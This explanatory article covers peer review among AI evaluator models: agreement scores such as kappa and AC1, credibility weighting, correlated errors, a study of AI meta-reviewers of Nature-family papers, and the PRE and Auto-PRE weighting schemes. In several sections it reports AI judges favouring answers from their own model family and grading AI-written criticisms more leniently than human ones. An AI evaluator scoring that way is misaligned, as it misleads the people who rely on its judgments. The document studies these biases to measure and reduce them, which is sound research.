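# Peer review among AI evaluator models: agreement scores, credibility weighting and correlated errors

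## What it means for one AI evaluator to review another

In peer review among AI evaluators, AI models check, score or weight one another's assessments of a piece of work, such as a chatbot's answer, a computer program or a scientific paper. An evaluator, or judge, is the model that assesses the work, and its assessment can be a score, a label, a preference between two answers or a written critique. Almost all judges are large language models (LLMs), the text-producing systems behind chatbots, and researchers call the general practice of using LLMs to assess work "LLM-as-a-judge". Several judges form a panel when they assess the same work and a rule combines their assessments into one verdict.

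The survey *Agent-as-a-Judge* (2026) defines a judge as a function, ŷ = J(x, C), that takes the work x and a supplied context C, such as the original question and a scoring guide, and returns a verdict ŷ. The definition does not include the correct answer. Checking whether a verdict is right requires ground truth, meaning the correct answer or a human label that stands in for it, but people mostly use AI judges where ground truth is scarce.

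### Why people distrust a single judge

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, and annotators disagree with each other, which makes it hard to evaluate a model continuously during training or to rank many models on a public leaderboard. Older automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE are cheap, but they only count the words and phrases that a text shares with a reference text. *Meta-Judging with Large Language Models* (Silva, Mendes and Gonçalo Oliveira, 2026) points out that these metrics often track human judgment poorly on complex or creative tasks. Developers now use AI judges instead to compare models, to supply the reward in reinforcement learning (training by trial and feedback) and to filter machine-written training data, so a judge's mistakes can pass into the next model.

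On some tasks, a single AI judge agrees with a person about as often as a second person would. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a test of AI agents on software design, two people independently checked 852 criteria and agreed on 89.6% of them. A single AI judgment agreed with one of these people on 89.9% of criteria on average.

Judges also respond to features unrelated to quality. *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) traces this line of research to Zheng and colleagues, who found in 2023 that judges favoured answers because of their position (position bias), their length (verbosity bias) or their origin in the judge's own model family (self-enhancement bias). Later studies found other biases, including a preference for eloquent but less accurate answers. Newer models are less biased. *Toward Robust LLM-Based Judges* (2026) measured twelve biases and reported an overall bias rate of 35.2 for GPT-3.5-Turbo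 and 10.2 for the later Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges, including leading models of April 2026, and found that answer length no longer had much effect on verdicts, but the order of the answers still influenced some judges. They showed judges each pair of answers in both orders and measured how far the win rate of the first-placed answer was from 50%. The gap was 0.4 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.6, 12.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 19.2 for Qwen 3 8B. The two judges with the largest gaps gave almost the same verdicts on repeated runs, so asking a biased judge the same question again does not expose the bias.

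Researchers can correct an unreliable judge's verdicts using a human anchor, a set of human-labelled items that shows how far off the judge is. However, *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues (2025) that when the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates, no such correction can cut the number of human labels required by more than half. For the strongest models, there may be no more capable judge, which is one reason to try several judges and have them check each other.

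### Two kinds of review

A review, in the sense that matters here, is a second evaluator's check of an assessment. It can happen in two ways.

In direct review, a second evaluator reads the first one's assessment and grades it. Silva and colleagues call this evaluator a meta-judge, or "judge of judges". It receives the original question, the answer and the first judge's verdict, often with the reasons, and it grades the verdict, corrects it or chooses among several verdicts. They describe a system by Li and colleagues (2025) in which several models score existing judgments against a rubric and discard those below a threshold. The system improved precision by more than 15% on JudgeBench, a set of items with objectively correct labels. In another system, by Wu and colleagues, one model writes answers, judges them and then judges its own judgments, and the results become training data for the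 next round. Ma and colleagues, however, had a meta-judge either pick the best judgment from a pool or write a final one from all of them, and found it about as prone to bias as a single judge, with a modest improvement on position bias.

In the parallel kind, the second evaluator receives the same work, without the first assessment, and produces its own. Somebody then compares the two.

A meta-judge can catch a specific fault in another evaluator's work, such as a critique that says a paper lacks a control experiment when there is one on page six. But it has already seen the other evaluator's verdict, and researchers have documented a bandwagon effect in which judges drift towards an opinion they have read. Parallel review removes that influence, but it shows only whether the assessments match, not which one is wrong when they differ. Most of the statistics in this field come from parallel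 review, because matches are easy to count.

### Raw agreement, Cohen's kappa and Gwet's AC1

An agreement score is a number for how often, or how closely, two evaluators give the same assessment. The simplest is raw agreement, the share of items on which they match. Take two reviewers who each pass or fail the same 100 answers, with these invented results:

| | Second reviewer passes | Second reviewer fails | Total |
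|---|---|---|---|
| First reviewer passes | 82 | 8 | 90 |
| First reviewer fails | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Total | 90 | 10 | 100 |

The two reviewers both pass 82 of the 100 answers and both fail 2, so their raw agreement is 84%. This is only slightly above chance, because both reviewers pass most answers. Two reviewers who each passed 90% of answers at random, without reading them, would on average both pass 81% and both fail 1%, for 82% agreement.

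Chance-corrected agreement is an attempt to remove this. The common form is

$$\text{score} = \frac{p_a - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

where $p_a$ is raw agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement that chance alone would produce. The numerator is the agreement beyond chance, and the denominator is the most that it could have been. A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance.

Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed in 1960, takes chance to mean that both reviewers guess on every item, each at their usual rate. If the first passes a share $\pi_A$ of items and the second a share $\pi_B$, then

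$$p_e = \pi_A \pi_B + (1-\pi_A)(1-\pi_B)$$

When each reviewer passes 90% of the answers, the agreement expected by chance is 0.82, and kappa is (0.84 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.11. Kappa is this low because, as the table shows, the second reviewer fails only two of the ten answers that the first fails, and a reviewer failing answers at random at the same rate would fail one of them on average.

Gwet's AC1 starts from another picture of chance. Gwet (2008), in *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, assumes that a rater guesses only on some items, by the flip of a fair coin, and is certain about the rest. Nobody can observe which items those are, so he estimates their share from how evenly the ratings spread over the two categories. With $\pi$ as the average pass rate, the estimate is $4\pi(1-\pi)$, which is 1 when half the items pass and falls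 towards 0 when nearly all or nearly none do. Coin flips produce a match half the time, so

$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2} \times 4\pi(1-\pi) = 2\pi(1-\pi)$$

At a pass rate of 0.9, the estimated share of guesswork is 36%, chance agreement is 18%, and AC1 is (0.84 − 0.18) / (1 − 0.18) = 0.80.

The same 100 pairs of verdicts give a kappa of 0.11 and an AC1 of 0.80. Landis and Koch devised a verbal scale for kappa that many researchers also apply to AC1. On that scale, the first score is "slight" agreement and the second is "substantial". *Gwet's AC1 is not a substitute for Cohen's kappa* (Vach and Gerke, 2023) explains why the two chance corrections, 82% for kappa and 18% for AC1, add up to 100%. It shows that AC1's correction, $2\pi(1-\pi)$, is exactly the rate at which two independent raters with the same pass rate would disagree. AC1 therefore compares observed agreement with expected disagreement,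 while kappa compares it with expected agreement. If the two reviewers had each passed half of the answers and still agreed on 84%, both scores would be 0.68. If agreement stays at 84% while the pass rate moves away from one half, kappa falls and AC1 rises.

Gwet was addressing a real problem. In his table of 125 people, two raters agree on 94.4%, yet Scott's pi, a measure closely related to kappa, is slightly below zero. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1* (Wongpakaran et al., 2013), a study of psychiatric diagnoses that Gwet co-authored, found the same pattern. For one disorder, two raters agreed that nine of ten patients did not have it and differed on the tenth. Kappa was 0 and AC1 was 0.89. It seems perverse to treat that much agreement as worthless. Several AI studies have also favored Gwet's approach, including *Has LLM Screening Performance Stalled in Software Engineering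 Systematic Reviews?* (2026), where most papers fall into one category, and *Query-Document Dense Vectors for LLM Relevance Judgment Bias Analysis* (2026), where relevant documents are rare.

AC1 can be high even when reviewers agree only by chance. The two random reviewers agree on 82% of answers, although their verdicts are unrelated. Kappa is 0, as it should be, but AC1 is 0.78. Vach and Gerke consider the lowest agreement possible when both raters pass 90%, which is 80%, and AC1 is still 0.76. AC1 can fall very little at pass rates like these, so a score of 0.80 there is not a strong result. In Gwet's own table of 125 people, the raters also never agreed on a negative case. Kappa's low score is more informative when the goal is to find the rare bad item.

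Neither coefficient corrects the other's flaws. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) notes that "chance" agreement is derived from a model of how raters would behave if they had no real agreement, rather than observed, and that different models give different baselines. It therefore makes sense to report the pass rates and the full table beside any score. Skewed verdicts are common among AI judges. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) describes safety judges that label nearly everything "safe", which inflates their raw agreement just as the 90% pass rate did above.

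Comparisons between raw and corrected figures need the same care. On MT-Bench, a collection of paired chatbot answers with expert preferences, Norman and colleagues report that Gemini 3.1 Pro matched the human label 84.9% of the time but had a kappa of only 0.51. They attribute the drop to chance correction, but their raw figure leaves out items that people judged a tie. If people had used the three labels equally often, guessing would match the human label a third of the time, and 84.9% agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77. The handling of ties therefore probably explains much of the gap.

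Gwet's derivation also assumes that a rater who is not guessing is right. Kappa neither assumes nor tests this. Both formulas discount agreement that comes from guessing, but if two evaluators are confidently wrong about the same item, both formulas count it as genuine agreement.

### Credibility weights

A panel has to turn several assessments into one. The plain average gives every evaluator the same influence. A weighted average gives evaluator i a share $w_i$, its credibility weight, with the shares adding up to 1:

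$$S = w_1 s_1 + w_2 s_2 + \dots + w_n s_n$$

Suppose three evaluators score an essay 8, 7 and 3 out of 10, and an essay needs 6 to pass. The plain average is 6.0, so the essay just passes. If comparison with a human anchor shows that the third evaluator is by far the most accurate, the panel's designer might set the weights at 0.2, 0.2 and 0.6. The score is then 1.6 + 1.4 + 1.8 = 4.8, and the essay fails. If there is no human anchor, the designer may instead give more weight to evaluators that agree with their peers. The first two usually agree with each other and the third often differs from them, so the weights become 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2. The score is then 3.2 + 2.8 + 0.6 = 6.6, and the essay passes.

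The essay and the three assessments have not changed. The formula is trivial, and the difficulty is in deciding how to set the weights. Weighting evaluators by agreement makes sense if they agree because they judge well. But if the first two both overrate fluent prose, the same procedure gives them more weight because of that shared bias and discounts the only evaluator that identified the problem.

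### Condorcet's jury theorem and its condition

The mathematical case for panels dates to 1785, when the French mathematician and philosopher Condorcet considered a group that decides by majority vote between two options, one of them correct. The modern version of his result in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* assumes that every member has the same probability of being right, and that this probability exceeds one half. It also assumes that members are right or wrong independently of each other, so learning that one of them erred doesn't change the probability that another did. Under these assumptions, the majority's probability of being right increases as the group grows (in odd numbers, to avoid ties) and approaches 1.

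Adding judges can quickly make a majority vote more accurate. If each judge is right 70% of the time, independently of the others, all three judges on a panel are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441. The majority is therefore right about 78% of the time. With nine such judges, this rises to 90%, because correct verdicts outnumber mistakes more often in a larger panel. If each judge is right less than half the time, a larger panel does worse.

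Parallel review, which keeps judges from seeing each other's verdicts, makes their votes independent only in the causal sense that no vote influences another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that votes can still be correlated because of common causes. Voters who have heard the same lying witness, for example, will tend to make the same mistake, even in a secret ballot. For AI judges, the common cause may be a scoring guide, a misleading answer or overlapping training data. The result is correlated errors, mistakes that evaluators make on the same items more often than you would expect from their separate error rates. Kohli found that, because of such errors, a panel of nine judges provided about as much information as two independent ones would.

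Correlated errors make a unanimous verdict less reliable. Three independent judges with 70% accuracy, deciding between two options, agree unanimously 37% of the time, and their unanimous verdicts are right 93% of the time. Three judges with the same accuracy that always make the same mistakes are unanimous every time, but right only 70% of the time. Their agreement score is perfect, yet their shared verdict is no more reliable than a single judge's.

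Gun (2026), in *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors*, proves that an error common to all the models leaves their raw agreement unchanged. The proof splits each model's output into the correct value, an error that all the models share and an error of its own. Subtracting one model's output from another's cancels the first two parts and leaves only the models' individual errors. Gun compares the models to four witnesses who watched an event through the same window and all missed whatever the window hid.

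He tested this on 15,600 annual company reports, from which four models extracted covenant thresholds, the numerical limits that lenders impose on a borrower's finances. When he changed a rule that all four shared so that loan agreements attached to a report also counted, each model flagged 2.6 to 3.0 percentage points more of the reports, but disagreement between any two models changed by at most 0.3 points. He then had other AI models read a sample of reports in full, and they found a threshold in about 5% of those where all four had agreed there was none. That 5% is an estimate that depends on the accuracy of the models that read the sample.

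AI judges can also err together by being too lenient. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), four AI judges and several clinicians assessed whether medical answers showed appropriate uncertainty. On a sample of 50 answers, the stricter clinician approved 52%, and each of the four judges approved between 14 and 32 percentage points more. The sample is small and clinicians differ among themselves, but averaging the four judges' results cannot match that clinician's standard, because all four are more lenient.

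Agreement is still some evidence that an answer is correct. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) studied the simplest case, a model's agreement with itself over 50 attempts at the same question, and found that higher agreement was associated with correct answers in all twelve conditions, though the link was weak. On a set of graduate-level science questions, when at least 80% of the attempts by OpenAI's older GPT-4.1 model gave the same answer, that answer was wrong 48% of the time.

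Two evaluators may agree on an item because both know the answer or because both made the same mistake, and raw agreement scores count these cases equally. A protocol in which AI judges check and weight one another therefore needs another reason to think that their agreement comes from knowledge. The questions for each system researchers have built are what that reason could be and whether it still holds when the judges share mistakes.

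## AI models that review the reviews of Nature-family papers

Kim, Yoon and colleagues (2026), in *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, had scientists check whether the criticisms in peer reviews of scientific papers were sound, then gave the same job to AI models. Both groups judged the same criticisms, which makes it possible to compare how often people agree with people, models with people, and models with models.

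### The papers, the reviewers and the scientists

The study, published in May 2026, covers 82 papers from *Nature* and its sister journals, 73 of them from *Nature Communications*. For every paper, the journal had released the referees' reports and the authors had posted the pre-review manuscript. The AI reviewers could therefore work from the same version as the human referees.

GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3.0 Pro wrote the reviews. Each could open the manuscript, figures, supplementary files and code, run programs, and search the web. The researchers blocked the publishers' sites so that no model could find the referees' reports. Each model could raise at most five criticisms and had to support each one with quotations.

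Kim and colleagues split all the human and AI reviews into 2,960 individual criticisms. Then 45 scientists spent 469 hours judging criticisms of papers from their own fields. They first decided whether a criticism's main point was correct and clearly stated. If it was, they rated the criticism as significant, marginally significant or not significant. If it was at least marginally significant, they decided whether the reviewer had given enough evidence. A criticism that is correct, significant and well supported counts as "fully positive".

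For 27 of the papers, a second scientist independently judged every criticism, so 908 criticisms have two human verdicts each. Referees wrote 568 of these criticisms, and AI models wrote the other 340.

### How the human and AI reviews fared

On each paper, the scientists also named the best and the worst of the human referees. The table gives averages across papers.

| Reviewer | Correct | Significance (0 to 2) | Enough evidence | Fully positive |
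|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best referee | 92.3% | 1.39 | 92.2% | 48.2% |
| Worst referee | 79.1% | 1.30 | 89.7% | 36.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.2% | 1.61 | 97.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.7% | 1.53 | 96.5% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 81.9% | 1.56 | 89.5% | 50.2% |

The AI reviewers were wrong more often than the best referee, but their correct points were more important. On the combined measure, only GPT-5.2's lead over the best referee is statistically significant.

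The limit of five criticisms probably helped the models here, although Kim and colleagues call it a stricter bar for AI. The models had instructions to raise only significant issues, most important first, while referees averaged 8.8 criticisms each and had no reason to leave out small ones. When the scientists compared whole reviews, they rated GPT-5.2 as good as or better than the best referee on 48.6% of papers, Claude Opus 4.5 on 32.1% and Gemini 3.0 Pro on 30.3%.

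The scientists also complained that the AI reviewers repeated each other. If you take one criticism from each of two AI reviews of the same paper, the two make the same point 20.9% of the time. For two human referees the figure is 3.4%. (GPT-5.4 did this matching. On a test set of 164 pairs, it agreed with human labels 92.7% of the time.)

List length explains part of that sixfold difference. Two reviewers who share three points have 3 matches among 16 possible pairs (19%) if each lists four points, but 3 among 81 (4%) if each lists nine. A fairer comparison is the share of a panel's criticisms that only one member raised. On the 53 papers with three reviews of each kind, this was 3.1 of 12.7 criticisms for the AI panels (24%) and 11.5 of 25.8 for the human ones (45%). Members of the AI panels still repeated each other more, but by a factor of less than two.

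### Agreement between scientists and AI meta-reviewers

Three newer models, Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, then judged the 908 criticisms that two scientists had judged. The models used the same three criteria and had access to the paper's files. The table shows raw agreement, with the chance-corrected score Gwet's AC1 in brackets.

| Who is compared | Correctness | Significance | Evidence |
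|---|---|---|---|
| Two scientists | 85.8% (0.82) | 59.9% (0.44) | 88.0% (0.86) |
| First scientist and a model | 81.5–87.9% (0.77–0.86) | 54.0–56.9% (0.43–0.44) | 85.3–87.4% (0.83–0.86) |
| Second scientist and a model | 82.4–85.3% (0.77–0.82) | 61.6–64.5% (0.52–0.55) | 91.1–93.3% (0.90–0.93) |
| Two models | 88.8–92.0% (0.86–0.91) | 85.3–89.3% (0.83–0.88) | 90.9–93.3% (0.90–0.93) |

By these figures, a model agreed with a scientist about as closely as a second scientist did. The models agreed with one another far more closely, especially on significance. On evidence, however, the second scientist agreed with the models as often as the models agreed with one another.

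The scientists' agreement on correctness comes mostly from criticisms they both accepted. Both accepted 743 of the 908 criticisms. At least one scientist rejected the other 165, but both rejected only 36 of those, so Cohen's kappa is only 0.28. Kim and colleagues chose AC1 as their main measure because the verdicts are so lopsided, but a model could match the scientists' AC1 of 0.82 and still be unable to spot a bad criticism.

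The same problem affects the result on significance. With three labels, AC1's correction for chance is

$$p_e = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_k \pi_k(1-\pi_k)$$

where $\pi_k$ is the share of verdicts that carry label k. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro agreed on 85.3% of criticisms, with an AC1 of 0.83. Those two numbers fit together only if $p_e$ is about 0.135, which happens when roughly 85% of the verdicts carry the same label. The other two pairs of models give similar results. The common label has to be "significant", because no other label would match the scientists so often.

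The models seem to have called nearly every criticism significant. The scientists used that label for between 55% and 60% of the criticisms they considered correct, so a judge who always answered "significant" would match a scientist about that often. The models matched the scientists 59% of the time on average, which is no better than such a judge could do.

It also makes the models' agreement with each other less impressive. Kappa is about 0.5 for two models, with a wide margin of error because the published scores are rounded, and 0.31 for two scientists. The models still agree more than the scientists do, but the gap is much smaller than the one between the models' 0.83 to 0.88 and the scientists' 0.44.

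### Less noise, a shared style or a shared error

One explanation for the extra agreement is that people are less consistent than models. The scientists had no training session, and a tired expert could easily waver between "significant" and "marginally significant". Models that applied the scientists' standard more consistently would agree with each other more.

But steadier models would also agree with scientists more often than scientists agree with each other, because only one side of each comparison would be inconsistent. Suppose a scientist picks the correct label under the common standard 75% of the time and a model does so 93% of the time, and their mistakes are independent and split evenly between the other two labels. Two scientists would then agree on about 60% of criticisms and two models on 87%, both close to the real figures. A scientist and a model would agree on 71%, but the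 real average is 59%, so steadiness alone does not explain the pattern.

Kim and colleagues conclude that the models have "converge[d] on a shared judgment style", and the figures on significance support that, but the source of the style is less clear. All three models worked from the same long prompt, which defined a significant criticism as any that would genuinely help the paper, gave examples such as missing statistics and undefined figure annotations, and reserved the middle label for typos and matters of taste. The scientists saw shorter definitions without those examples. The prompt alone might make all three models generous in the same way. The study did not give each model a different prompt or give the scientists the models' prompt, either of which would separate the prompt's effect from the models' own tendencies.

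The models' shared style is also a shared error if the models are wrong where they differ from scientists. Judgments of significance can only be checked against expert opinion, and the experts disagree with each other on 40% of criticisms. Kim and colleagues say they have no direct evidence on whether the models' standard is closer to the truth than the human one. James Zou, interviewed in Stanford HAI's *AI's Growing Role as Scientific Peer Reviewer*, considers AI weaker at judging novelty and significance than at finding checkable mistakes. If he is right, the models' agreement is least trustworthy on significance, where it most exceeds agreement among people.

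Correctness is easier to check, because it often depends on what the paper contains. GPT-5.4 disagreed with the first scientist on 18.0% of criticisms and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 18.5%. If those disagreements were independent, both models would disagree with the scientist on the same criticism about 3% of the time. But the models disagreed with each other on only 11.2% of criticisms, so they must have both disagreed with the scientist on nearly 13%.

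These would be correlated errors if the scientist was always right, but the numbers would be the same if the scientist misread the paper and both models read it correctly. The second scientist also disagreed with the first on 14.2% of criticisms, so human misreadings could account for a good part of the overlap.

The criticisms on which both scientists agree are a better human standard for judging the model. Kim and colleagues examined cases where GPT-5.4 contradicted both scientists, and found 41 valid criticisms that it had rejected and 13 invalid ones that it had accepted. The list is probably incomplete, since the agreement figures imply nearly 100 such cases, but it shows how the model goes wrong.

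Most often, GPT-5.4 dismissed a whole criticism because something in the paper partly answered it. One referee asked the authors to state the number of subjects for each analysis in a consistent place. GPT-5.4 marked the criticism incorrect because the paper usually gave the number. Both scientists accepted the criticism because it was about consistency. The model also tended to accept claims written in confident technical language. An AI reviewer wrote that one paper's method was mathematically impossible because of a known problem with data on relative abundances. GPT-5.4 agreed, but the method corrected for that problem, and both scientists rejected the criticism.

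In another case, the AI that checked a criticism made the same mistake as the AI that wrote it. GPT-5.2 objected that a battery paper reported efficiencies above 100% without properly treating uncertainty. GPT-5.4 rated the point significant because efficiency was one of the paper's headline results. Both scientists rated it not significant, because specialists know that values slightly above 100% are a common measurement artefact. Both models apparently lacked this knowledge. The scientists' most common complaint about the AI reviewers, made in 54 comments, was that they treated accepted practice in a field as a flaw.

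Kim and colleagues leave the same analysis of Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro to later work. That analysis would show how often all three models contradicted both scientists on the same criticism, which the pairwise agreement scores do not show.

### Grading a model from the same family

Judges can favour text from their own model family, so Kim and colleagues compared each meta-reviewer's accuracy on its own family's criticisms with its accuracy on all AI-written ones. GPT-5.4 matched the scientists on correctness for 90.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms, compared with 85.3% of all AI-written ones, but on significance it matched them less often for GPT-5.2's criticisms (52.5% against 59.4%). Claude and Gemini were each more accurate on their own family's criticisms for one criterion and less accurate for the other two.

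Kim and colleagues take this as a sign of uneven self-preference and advise caution when a single meta-reviewer grades a model of its own family. The warning is sensible, but these numbers support it only weakly. A judge's accuracy falls whether it is too lenient or too harsh, so accuracy can't show favouritism. Each family also wrote only about 113 of the criticisms, so chance could produce gaps this large.

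The researchers still use an AI meta-reviewer in their benchmark, PeerReview Bench, because repeating 469 hours of expert work for every new model would cost too much. The benchmark is built on 78 of the papers and gives an AI reviewer two scores. Precision is the share of its criticisms that the AI meta-reviewer judges fully positive. Recall is the share of the referees' fully positive criticisms that the AI reviewer also raises. Precision depends on the AI meta-reviewer's judgment alone, while recall depends on human verdicts about which points matter and on GPT-5.4's decisions about whether two criticisms match.

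Among the twelve models on the main leaderboard, GPT-5.4 has the highest precision (93.8%) but a recall of only 26.6%. Claude Opus 4.5 has the best combined score, with 75.5% precision and 38.4% recall.

The scientists had graded reviews by three of the twelve models, so their grades can be compared with the AI meta-reviewer's. The scientists judged 60.0% of GPT-5.2's criticisms fully positive, and the AI meta-reviewer 88.9%. For Claude Opus 4.5 the figures are 53.1% and 75.5%, and for Gemini 3.0 Pro 50.2% and 53.4%. Some difference is natural, because the models wrote new reviews for the benchmark with a slightly updated version of the same software. Both graders rank the three models in the same order, but GPT-5.2's lead over Gemini is about ten points in the scientists' grades and 35 in the AI meta-reviewer's. A GPT judge that favours its own family would produce this wider gap, and so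 would any AI judge that gives higher scores to GPT-5.2's writing style. Kim and colleagues do not name the model that served as the benchmark's meta-reviewer, so readers cannot tell which scores their warning applies to.

There is better evidence that an AI meta-reviewer treats AI and human writing differently. Kim and colleagues simulated an editor who uses GPT-5.4 as a filter and keeps only the criticisms it judges fully positive. From panels of three human referees, the filter kept 58% of the criticisms that the scientists had judged fully positive and 36% of the rest. From panels of three AI reviewers, it kept 79% and 67%. GPT-5.4 was therefore more lenient towards AI criticisms than human ones, whether or not the scientists had judged them fully positive. The AI reviews' format, with its quotations and comments, may explain some of this. The filter also cut the number of good, non-duplicated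 criticisms from the human panels from 3.9 per paper to 1.9.

In *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best*, King and Worthington (2026) had Claude Opus 4.8 review 124 draft papers and asked GPT-5.5 to compare its reviews with those of well-paid human experts. GPT-5.5 ranked the AI review higher in 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the measure. Using a judge from another company rules out a model preferring its own family, but AI models may still share a standard across families. The three meta-reviewers in the Nature-family study also came from different companies, and they agreed with each other more than with people.

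Because AI judges may prefer AI writing in general, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style as a test, checked the reviews' claims against the manuscripts, and brought in three former journal editors. Dolan (2026) reports in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* that the editors judged ten pairs without knowing which review the AI had written, and also preferred the AI's in the large majority of cases. Their preference is stronger evidence than a second AI judge's would have been, because they are less likely to share GPT-5.5's biases, but ten pairs are too few to confirm the size of the margin.

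## PRE and PiCO, which weight reviewers by an exam or by consistency

In the Nature-family study, Kim and colleagues could check their AI meta-reviewers against scientists who had judged the same criticisms. Most panels of AI judges have far fewer human labels, or none. Some researchers set the judges' weights with an exam, and others infer them from the judges' own verdicts.

### PRE: an exam marked by people

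Exam-based weighting began at Tsinghua University with Chu, Ai and colleagues (2024), in *PRE*. In their system, the Peer Review Evaluator, a model has to qualify before it may review. Each candidate compares pairs of answers that people have already compared, and its mark $p$ is the share of pairs on which it picks the same answer as the people did. Candidates need more than 60% to pass. Those that pass review all the answers and vote, and the vote of reviewer $l$ has the weight

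$$w_l = \log\frac{p_l}{1-p_l}$$

A reviewer with a mark of 60% has a weight of 0.41, one with 70% has 0.85 and one with 80% has 1.39, so one 80% reviewer outvotes three 60% reviewers. If the reviewers give numerical scores instead of votes, PRE puts each reviewer's scores on a common scale, so that harsh and lenient reviewers count alike, and then takes the weighted average.

The logarithm comes from Bayes' rule. If two answers start out equally likely to be better, a vote from a reviewer who is right with probability $p$ multiplies the odds that the chosen answer is better by $p/(1-p)$. When reviewers err independently, these factors multiply, so their logarithms add. The weighted vote then picks the answer that is more likely to be better.

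Summing the weights is wrong when the reviewers' errors aren't independent. If three reviewers are each right 70% of the time but always make the same mistakes, and a fourth is right 85% of the time, the first three have a combined weight of 2.54 and the fourth has 1.73. The three therefore win every disagreement, and the panel is right 70% of the time, less often than the fourth reviewer alone.

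Chu and colleagues tested PRE with eleven models from 2023, ranging from GPT-4 and Claude-1 to small open models. Each model was both an author and a candidate reviewer. The models summarised 100 BBC news articles from the XSum dataset and answered 100 open-ended questions from NF-CATS. Crowd workers then assessed the work of seven of the models, giving 15,520 ratings at a cost of about $1,600. The workers often disagreed with each other, so no judge could match their labels all the time. Krippendorff's alpha, a chance-corrected agreement score for any number of raters, was 0.46 for their grades and 0.30 for their preferences.

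The table shows how often each method picked the same answer as the crowd workers, both when judges compared two answers directly and when they scored each answer separately.

| | XSum, direct | XSum, 1–5 | XSum, 0–100 | NF-CATS, direct | NF-CATS, 1–5 | NF-CATS, 0–100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 73.7% | 69.6% | 72.1% | 78.2% | 63.3% | 68.0% |
| PRE | 74.4% | 73.3% | 73.9% | 78.4% | 69.4% | 71.1% |
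| PRE without GPT-4 | 73.3% | 72.4% | 73.3% | 74.0% | 66.0% | 70.7% |

PRE beat GPT-4 in all six columns, but in direct comparisons its lead was less than one point and not statistically significant. Its gains were larger when judges scored answers separately. This may be partly because a single judge that scores in whole numbers gives many ties, and averaging several judges breaks them. PRE also had a small advantage because its exam used some of the same human labels as the final test.

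The exam helped. Accuracy on the summaries barely changed when Chu and colleagues lowered the pass mark or weighted reviewers equally. It fell noticeably only when they admitted every candidate and gave all of them equal weight. The exact formula therefore matters little, as long as the exam affects which models review or how much weight their reviews get.

### Did GPT-4 favour its own family?

One purpose of PRE was to reduce the bias of a single judge. Chu and colleagues measured this bias with a "preference gap" between models i and j:

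$$PG(i,j) = P_i(i \succ j) - P_j(i \succ j)$$

The first term is how often model i rates its own answer above j's, and the second is how often j also prefers i's answer. The gap was positive for 67% of model pairs in direct comparisons, 57% on the five-point scale and 76% on the 100-point scale, although the 57% result could be due to chance. GPT-4's gap was positive against each of the six other models in every format.

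That is weaker evidence of bias than it looks. If GPT-4's answer is better 80% of the time, and GPT-4 always picks the better answer while the other model guesses, the gap is 0.8 − 0.5 = 0.3 with no favouritism. GPT-4 was both the highest-ranked model in the group and the best judge, so it would have had positive gaps even without bias.

Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Auto-PRE*, a follow-up from the same university. They compared answers by GPT-3.5 and ChatGLM2-6B, a model from another developer, and kept the cases where people preferred ChatGLM2-6B's answer or called it a tie. GPT-4 still chose GPT-3.5's answer in 84% of these cases on XSum and 88% on NF-CATS. A fair judge would pick GPT-3.5 in about half the ties, so GPT-4 favoured it.

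But a panel of seven models, five of them from outside the GPT family, chose GPT-3.5 in 68% of the cases on XSum and 85% on NF-CATS. GPT-4 therefore favoured GPT-3.5 more than the panel did on the XSum summaries. On the NF-CATS questions, the panel favoured it nearly as much as GPT-4 did, so adding other models hardly reduced this preference. Adding PRE's human exam lowered the NF-CATS figure to 71% but raised the XSum figure to 77%.

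### Auto-PRE: an exam without human labels

Chen, Su and colleagues estimate that the human labels for one PRE exam cost about $115. Their system, Auto-PRE, replaces the labels with three automatic tests that together cost less than $1.

The consistency test shows a candidate the same two answers in both orders and counts how often it picks the same one. In the pertinence test, the candidate chooses between a relevant answer and a well-written answer to a slightly different question. GPT-4 writes some of these altered questions, for example by turning a request to define "Christian" into one to explain Buddhism. The self-confidence test checks whether a candidate is more confident in its verdicts on easy comparisons, such as GPT-4 against the weak model RWKV-7B, than on hard ones, such as GPT-4 against Claude. Confidence is the probability the model gives to its verdict or, for closed models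 whose probabilities aren't available, the confidence level it states.

A candidate qualifies if it does better than the average candidate on the first two tests and passes the third. Its weight is the average of its three marks.

With seven candidates, Auto-PRE matched people's preferences in direct comparisons on 74.6% of summaries, 78.2% of answers to questions and 81.6% of replies in everyday dialogue. PRE with its human-labelled exam reached 74.2%, 78.0% and 80.9%, so Auto-PRE did at least as well without the labels, although the differences are small. A cheaper version of Auto-PRE came within about half a percentage point of GPT-4's accuracy at a tenth of the cost.

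For the questions, however, only GPT-4 and ChatGLM-Pro passed all three tests. When a panel has two reviewers with unequal weights, the one with more weight decides every disagreement. The panel's accuracy was 78.21% and GPT-4's was 78.15%, so GPT-4 was probably judging nearly alone. The self-confidence test is also easy to pass by luck, because a candidate only has to be more confident on the easy set than on the hard one. A model whose confidence was unrelated to difficulty would pass about half the time.

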